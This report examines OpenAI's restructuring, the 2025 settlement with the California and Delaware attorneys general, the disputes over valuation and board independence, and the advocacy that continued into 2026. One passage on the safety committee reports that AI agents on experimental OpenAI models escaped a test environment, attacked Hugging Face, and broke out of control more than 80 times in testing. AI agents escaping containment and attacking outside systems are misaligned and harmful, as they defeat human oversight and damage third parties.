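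### An advisory commission, then subpoenas

On April 15, 2025, six days after the petition, OpenAI named the members of a commission to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work. They included the labor organizer Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former chief executive of The California Endowment, whose current chief executive had just signed the petition. The lawyers said the commission had asked every petitioner for input. Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* quotes a critic who objected that the commission had no bearing on whether the nonprofit would keep legal control. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the commission's advice was not binding, and it disbanded after issuing a report that called for more transparency and a clearer separation between the charitable mission and the business.

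OpenAI was friendlier to the coalition in private than in its legal filings. It emailed individual members offering a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals," while its lawyers told Bonta that some of the petitioners' arguments echoed those of OpenAI's competitors. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity forwarded the offer and the lawyers' statement to Obsolete and complained that OpenAI was implying the coalition worked with Musk.

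OpenAI then used its lawsuit with Musk to demand documents from its critics. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an October 2025 article in The Verge, lists the San Francisco Foundation among at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed subpoenas. The Chronicle of Philanthropy confirms that the foundation received one and reports that OpenAI wanted the nonprofits' internal communications about their organizing and funding, and was looking for ties to Musk. Advocates saw this as intimidation, and Ross called the subpoenas "distressing."

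The fullest public account comes from Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that a sheriff's deputy served its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home at dinnertime in August. OpenAI asked for his private communications about SB 53, a state AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

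OpenAI did not comment to The Verge or answer the Chronicle's questions, but its executives and lawyers defended the subpoenas elsewhere. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation, and that Encode had supported Musk in the case without fully disclosing its funding. Ann O'Leary, who had signed the letter to Bonta, said the subpoenas were meant to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

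It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask who funds Encode, since Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments. Communications about a state bill are much harder to connect to the lawsuit. The case for questioning the San Francisco Foundation also looks weak, because the coalition had taken its arguments to Bonta, and the coalition's most visible link to Musk was that it used his bid as a minimum price.

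Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one." Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying that Musk did not fund it. Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had not replied as of October 10.

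## What the October 2025 settlement granted and what has followed

In late October 2025, Bonta and Jennings let the restructuring go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions on control and safety. The nonprofit kept the power to choose the PBC's directors and received about a quarter of the PBC's shares. Nothing went to independent charities. California's terms are in the Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27. Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection a day later, on much the same terms.

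### The terms

The settlement kept the nonprofit's main powers from the May plan, including the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. These powers come with a special class of shares that only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up, and the PBC needs the nonprofit's consent to create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. The nonprofit can also remove directors. As Not For Private Gain noted in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove them too, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, those shareholders would now need about nine-tenths of the stock the nonprofit doesn't own to reach two-thirds without its votes. They are therefore fairly unlikely to remove directors against the nonprofit's wishes, but this will become easier if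 new investors dilute its stake.

On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The PBC's actions in this area in effect require approval from the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can stop a release even if it falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot serve as a PBC director but can attend the PBC board's meetings.

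This goes well beyond what Delaware law requires of a PBC, but only for one kind of decision. Directors may not weigh lost revenue when deciding whether to release a model that could help criminals break into computers, but they probably can when deciding whether to lobby against a safety bill. The committee's exact powers are hard to judge because they are set out in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal.

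The two boards may overlap almost completely. Within a year, the nonprofit had to have one director besides Kolter who was not also on the PBC's board. Directors who serve on both must take annual training from the PBC's own compliance officer and outside lawyers on their separate duties.

The nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in its special voting rights or a move out of California. The office can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense, but it cannot veto the change and would have to sue to stop it. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him complete and accurate information, including its assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit.

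According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings wanted to keep the PBC's financial interests from diluting the safety mission, keep the nonprofit in control, and have the nonprofit treated fairly in both money and access to technology. The last aim helps explain an unusual term that requires the PBC to give the nonprofit research, models and staff time free of charge when the nonprofit reasonably needs them. The nonprofit's board has the last word on what is reasonable. In a 2025 statement from the California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, Bonta said the concessions he had secured would ensure that charitable assets served their intended purpose.

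The memorandum and Delaware's announcement contain nothing about an independent charity. Perhaps the two offices accepted OpenAI's argument that a transfer was unnecessary if the nonprofit kept control.

The table compares the coalition's demands with the result. Numbers in parentheses are paragraphs of California's memorandum.

| Demand | Result | Relevant terms |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the restructuring | Refused | Bonta agrees not to object (22) |
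| Full public accounting of the charity's assets | Refused | The PBC must report each year on its progress toward the mission (17), which is a different matter |
| Independent valuation | Partly met | Bonta relies on OpenAI's assurance that the deal is fair (22); Delaware hired Moelis to analyze it |
| A price for control | Refused | The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint directors, and nobody puts a price on it (2) |
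| Transfer to independent charities | Refused | The nonprofit keeps its assets and must use them for its stated purpose (6) |
| Independent board | Partly met | Kolter and one other director serve only on the nonprofit's board (10, 14) |

Some of these marks are debatable. Bonta never went to court to halt the restructuring, but OpenAI had already dropped the plan that the coalition first asked him to stop. "Partly met" is generous for the valuation, since Moelis worked for Delaware and the state's announcement includes none of the firm's figures.

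### Whether 26 percent was enough

The nonprofit's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion, based on recent investments that valued OpenAI at around $500 billion. Microsoft held slightly more, about 27 percent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025).

In dollars, the nonprofit got a third more than the coalition's $97.4 billion minimum. But OpenAI had become much more valuable since Musk made the bid behind that figure. As a share of the company, the bid looks bigger or smaller depending on which valuation one uses:

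| Valuation of OpenAI | Musk's bid as a share of it | The same share of $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $157 billion (October 2024) | 62% | $310 billion |
| $300 billion (used in the petition) | 32% | $162 billion |
| $340 billion (reported in January 2025) | 29% | $143 billion |

The $340 billion valuation that Not For Private Gain cites is the one investors were reportedly discussing just before the bid. It may be the fairest comparison, since the October 2024 valuation was already out of date. By that measure, the bid was only slightly above what the nonprofit received.

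Even so, the bid and the stake are not directly comparable, because the bid included control of OpenAI. If it had succeeded, the nonprofit would have had the money and no say in the company. In October the nonprofit received shares and kept the right to appoint directors, so one would expect the shares alone to be worth less than a bid for everything. But it also gave up its direct management of the business and its claim to all profits above the caps. The $130 billion is also a paper value, since the nonprofit probably could not sell that much stock without lowering the price.

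The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That increase would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. The warrant partly replaces the nonprofit's lost claim on very large profits. OpenAI calls the extra shares significant but has not disclosed how many there are or the details of the old profit caps. Without both, outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was fair.

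Not For Private Gain also warns that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for rapid growth, which might make the safety committee reluctant to stop a release. This seems right, though the nonprofit's $130 billion shareholding already creates a similar incentive.

The nonprofit did better than once seemed likely. In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that its stake might be worth about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain puts at 9 to 19 percent of the company.

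### Reactions

Judith Bell spoke for the San Francisco Foundation about the settlement, and Blackwell does not seem to have commented on it publicly. In its summary of the news coverage, the foundation wrote that the coalition commended Bonta for listening but still had concerns about the nonprofit's independence and the valuation of its assets. In *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, a CalMatters story published by LAist, Bell said of the overlapping boards, "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here." She also thought other startups might copy OpenAI to avoid taxes. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity said the company still influenced the nonprofit that was supposed to oversee it.

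The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The board's decision to fire Altman in 2023 is the obvious counterexample, but it does little to help OpenAI's case.

OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, praised the new structure and acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in discussions with the two states. OpenAI said the stake and warrant position the nonprofit to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. It did not answer CalMatters' questions about how the nonprofit would stay independent. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the safety committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, but that much would depend on its members and how close they were to OpenAI.

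Not For Private Gain was more positive than the coalition. It still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. It mainly regretted that the nonprofit had lost the right to govern AGI once OpenAI develops it.

The group was pleased that the PBC had to adopt OpenAI's Charter, which includes the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. But the promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so in the group's view it does not legally bind the company. The group also suggested that the states might now supervise OpenAI more closely in practice. Charity law covers less of the business than before, but the states have specific terms to enforce and regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders.

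### The coalition's 2026 letters

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026. He claimed that OpenAI had taken his money and then abandoned its nonprofit mission. The coalition thought the trial evidence justified reopening the settlement and asked Bonta to do so in a letter. It announced the letter on May 6 in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

The coalition wrote that OpenAI's leaders had judged possible structures by what they personally stood to gain, and that OpenAI might not have accounted for all of the nonprofit's assets. It also cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, as a reason to ask whether Microsoft had chosen the board. It asked Bonta for an independent valuation before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and for a review of whether the nonprofit's board was independent enough.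 By then it said the nonprofit's assets were worth at least $180 billion, nearly twice its 2025 figure. It did not explain how it calculated this.

Aguilar's claim that OpenAI may have withheld important facts while seeking Bonta's approval probably has the most legal potential. Bonta's promise not to object depends on complete information, so a serious omission could give him grounds to act. But the coalition raises this only as a possibility in its announcement and does not identify any fact that OpenAI withheld.

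A second letter, later in May, concerned OpenAI's contract to buy computing hardware from the chip company Cerebras. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras lists Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the director Adam D'Angelo and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever as investors. The coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing" and asked Bonta to obtain the relevant documents.

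The investments are a clear conflict of interest. Whether they amount to self-dealing depends on who approved the contract, what those people disclosed and whether OpenAI paid a fair price. None of this is established. OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the settlement, so it had no finished deal to hide from Bonta before the settlement, but it could have failed to mention the investments or any talks already under way. The coalition also relied on section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which, like the notice rule in its petition, may not bind a Delaware corporation.

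A jury had rejected Musk's lawsuit the week before because he had waited too long to sue. That verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Bonta does not seem to have reopened the agreement, and it is unclear whether he replied to either letter.

### A second independent director and a report card

On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board. He became the second director, after Kolter, to serve only on that board. California's memorandum refers to "one current NFP director," which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but Delaware's version has no such wording, and even OpenAI's critics agree that Christiano meets the requirement.

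Those critics published the *OpenAI Report Card* in October 2026. It seems to be the coalition's work, since it says the same people wrote the first May letter to Bonta. The *Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control but not its intent. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, including two finance executives who joined both in July. Christiano's expertise is a gain, and Not For Private Gain had asked for this kind of appointment, but the two directors who are not on the PBC's board can still be outvoted.

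The writers' strongest new material concerns business conflicts. According to a court filing they cite, Altman personally holds more than $2 billion in companies that have dealt with OpenAI. Taylor, the chair, also runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. The settlement requires most PBC directors to be independent but lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies, so it offers limited protection against ties like these.

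The report card is less reliable on safety. It says the settlement requires the nonprofit to staff and fund the safety committee properly. California's memorandum has no such term, although Not For Private Gain had recommended one. The report card also says OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring. But the memorandum leaves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation unchanged, so OpenAI probably changed a description it used elsewhere.

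They had stronger grounds for questioning how well the safety committee was working. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

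In mid-November the California Attorney General sued both the PBC and the nonprofit. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the investigation. It also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026) covers the obstruction allegation in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

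Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, whereas the coalition wanted an action to protect charitable assets. The case still bears on the settlement, because the safety committee oversees the development of models as well as their release. The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, the committee either did not know how OpenAI was testing its models or did not stop it. OpenAI disclosed further incidents after the attack and urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law, including with independent audits.

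### The nonprofit's grants and Anthropic's fund

When the settlement took effect, OpenAI said the nonprofit would commit $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks, but gave no timetable. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has since added a third program, for civil society and philanthropy.

On October 1, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation also announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., an average of about $300,000 each (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). This follows a $50 million fund launched in 2025. The recipients provide community services, run arts and cultural programs or produce local journalism. They can spend the money as they choose and do not have to use OpenAI's products, which partly addresses the worry that the nonprofit would use its grants to help the company's business.

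The two funds together equal less than 0.1% of the nonprofit's $130 billion stake. They are only part of its giving, though, and the $25 billion commitment matters far more. A charity whose wealth is mostly shares in a private company also cannot spend it quickly.

In November 2026, OpenAI's rival Anthropic committed $50 million to a donor advised fund at Blackwell's foundation. This money is also for community groups, and San Francisco Foundation (2026) announced that groups in the Bay Area should receive it by the end of 2027. In such a fund, the donor recommends grants, but the foundation legally owns the money and makes the final decision. The first four grants total $500,000 and are for a food bank, the meals and services charity GLIDE, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy program. Blackwell said Anthropic was "making a real commitment to the place it calls home."
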